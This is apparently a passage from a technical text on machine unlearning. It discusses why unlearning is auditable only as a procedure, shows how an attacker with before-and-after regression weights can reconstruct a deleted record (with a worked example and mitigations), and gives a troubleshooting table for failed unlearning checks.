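Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that a neural network's weights don't identify the data that produced them, because different datasets can lead to the same weights. A record of the training run doesn't fully solve the problem, because other batches of examples can produce the same updates. They conclude that unlearning is well defined only for an algorithm, not for an individual model. A company can show an auditor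 that it ran a suitable procedure, but it can't do so with the finished weights alone.

This conclusion supports testing an edit over many seeds and forget sets, because such a test evaluates the procedure. The test doesn't show that the company applied the procedure to a particular request. To check that, an auditor would need, for example, the code, the deletion records and a chance to rerun the edit.

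### Recovering the deleted record

Matching retraining doesn't guarantee privacy either. The earlier example of two published means showed that exact retraining can expose a deleted number. Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024) show in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* that an attacker who has the linear regression models from before and after a deletion can recover the whole deleted record almost perfectly. Related attacks work on other kinds of model.

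The Newton formula explains how. In linear regression with a fixed penalty or none, the weights before and after one deletion satisfy

H_R(w_R − w) = g_F = (xᵀw − y)x.

Multiplying the change in the weights by the curvature of the loss on the retained data therefore gives a multiple of the deleted features. The attacker may be able to estimate that curvature from similar public data, without the training data.

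Suppose a model predicts y from one feature t, with intercept 3 and slope 4. After one example is deleted, retraining gives intercept 2 and slope 1. The three retained examples have t = −1, 0 and 1, so H_R has 3 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying H_R by the change in the weights, (−1, −3), gives (−3, −6). The intercept's feature is always 1, so the old model's prediction error on the deleted example was −3, and that example's t was −6/−3 = 2. The old model predicts 3 + 4 × 2 = 11 for it, so its target was 11 − (−3) = 14.

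An influence edit leaks in the same way, with H in place of H_R. Deleting several records together makes the attack harder, because the calculation then gives only the sum of their gradients. Differentially private training offers stronger protection. Comparing the edited model with retrained ones can't reveal this risk, so a developer who publishes successive versions of a model has to assess it separately.

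### Diagnosing a failed check

The direction of a mismatch often suggests its cause. Bui and colleagues note that repeated unlearning requests can make the model forget too little or lose accuracy on retained data. The table covers both errors, along with failures that appear after a single edit.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Forget accuracy doesn't change | Retraining wouldn't change it either; the damping is too heavy; or the model fits the forget set so well that its gradients are almost zero | Look at the retrained models first. If they differ from the edited one, lower γ or set a longer step using trial forget sets. If the gradients are almost zero, retrain. |
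| Accuracy collapses on all data | Too little damping produces a huge step; negative curvature reverses part of it; or a γ meant for an averaged loss is far too small for a summed one | Check the step's length, switch to the Gauss-Newton matrix, and raise or rescale γ. |
| Forget accuracy falls below that of the retrained models | The curvature estimate is too low; the step has a fixed length that doesn't suit this forget set; or the developer tuned the edit for the lowest forget accuracy | Correct the step's length with one more Hessian-vector product, and tune it against retrained models on trial forget sets. |
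| The model drifts further from retraining with each request | The stored curvature is out of date; or each edit uses only the forget-set gradient and leaves earlier errors in place | Recompute the curvature, use the full retain-set gradient, track the gradient residual, and retrain when it passes a set limit. |
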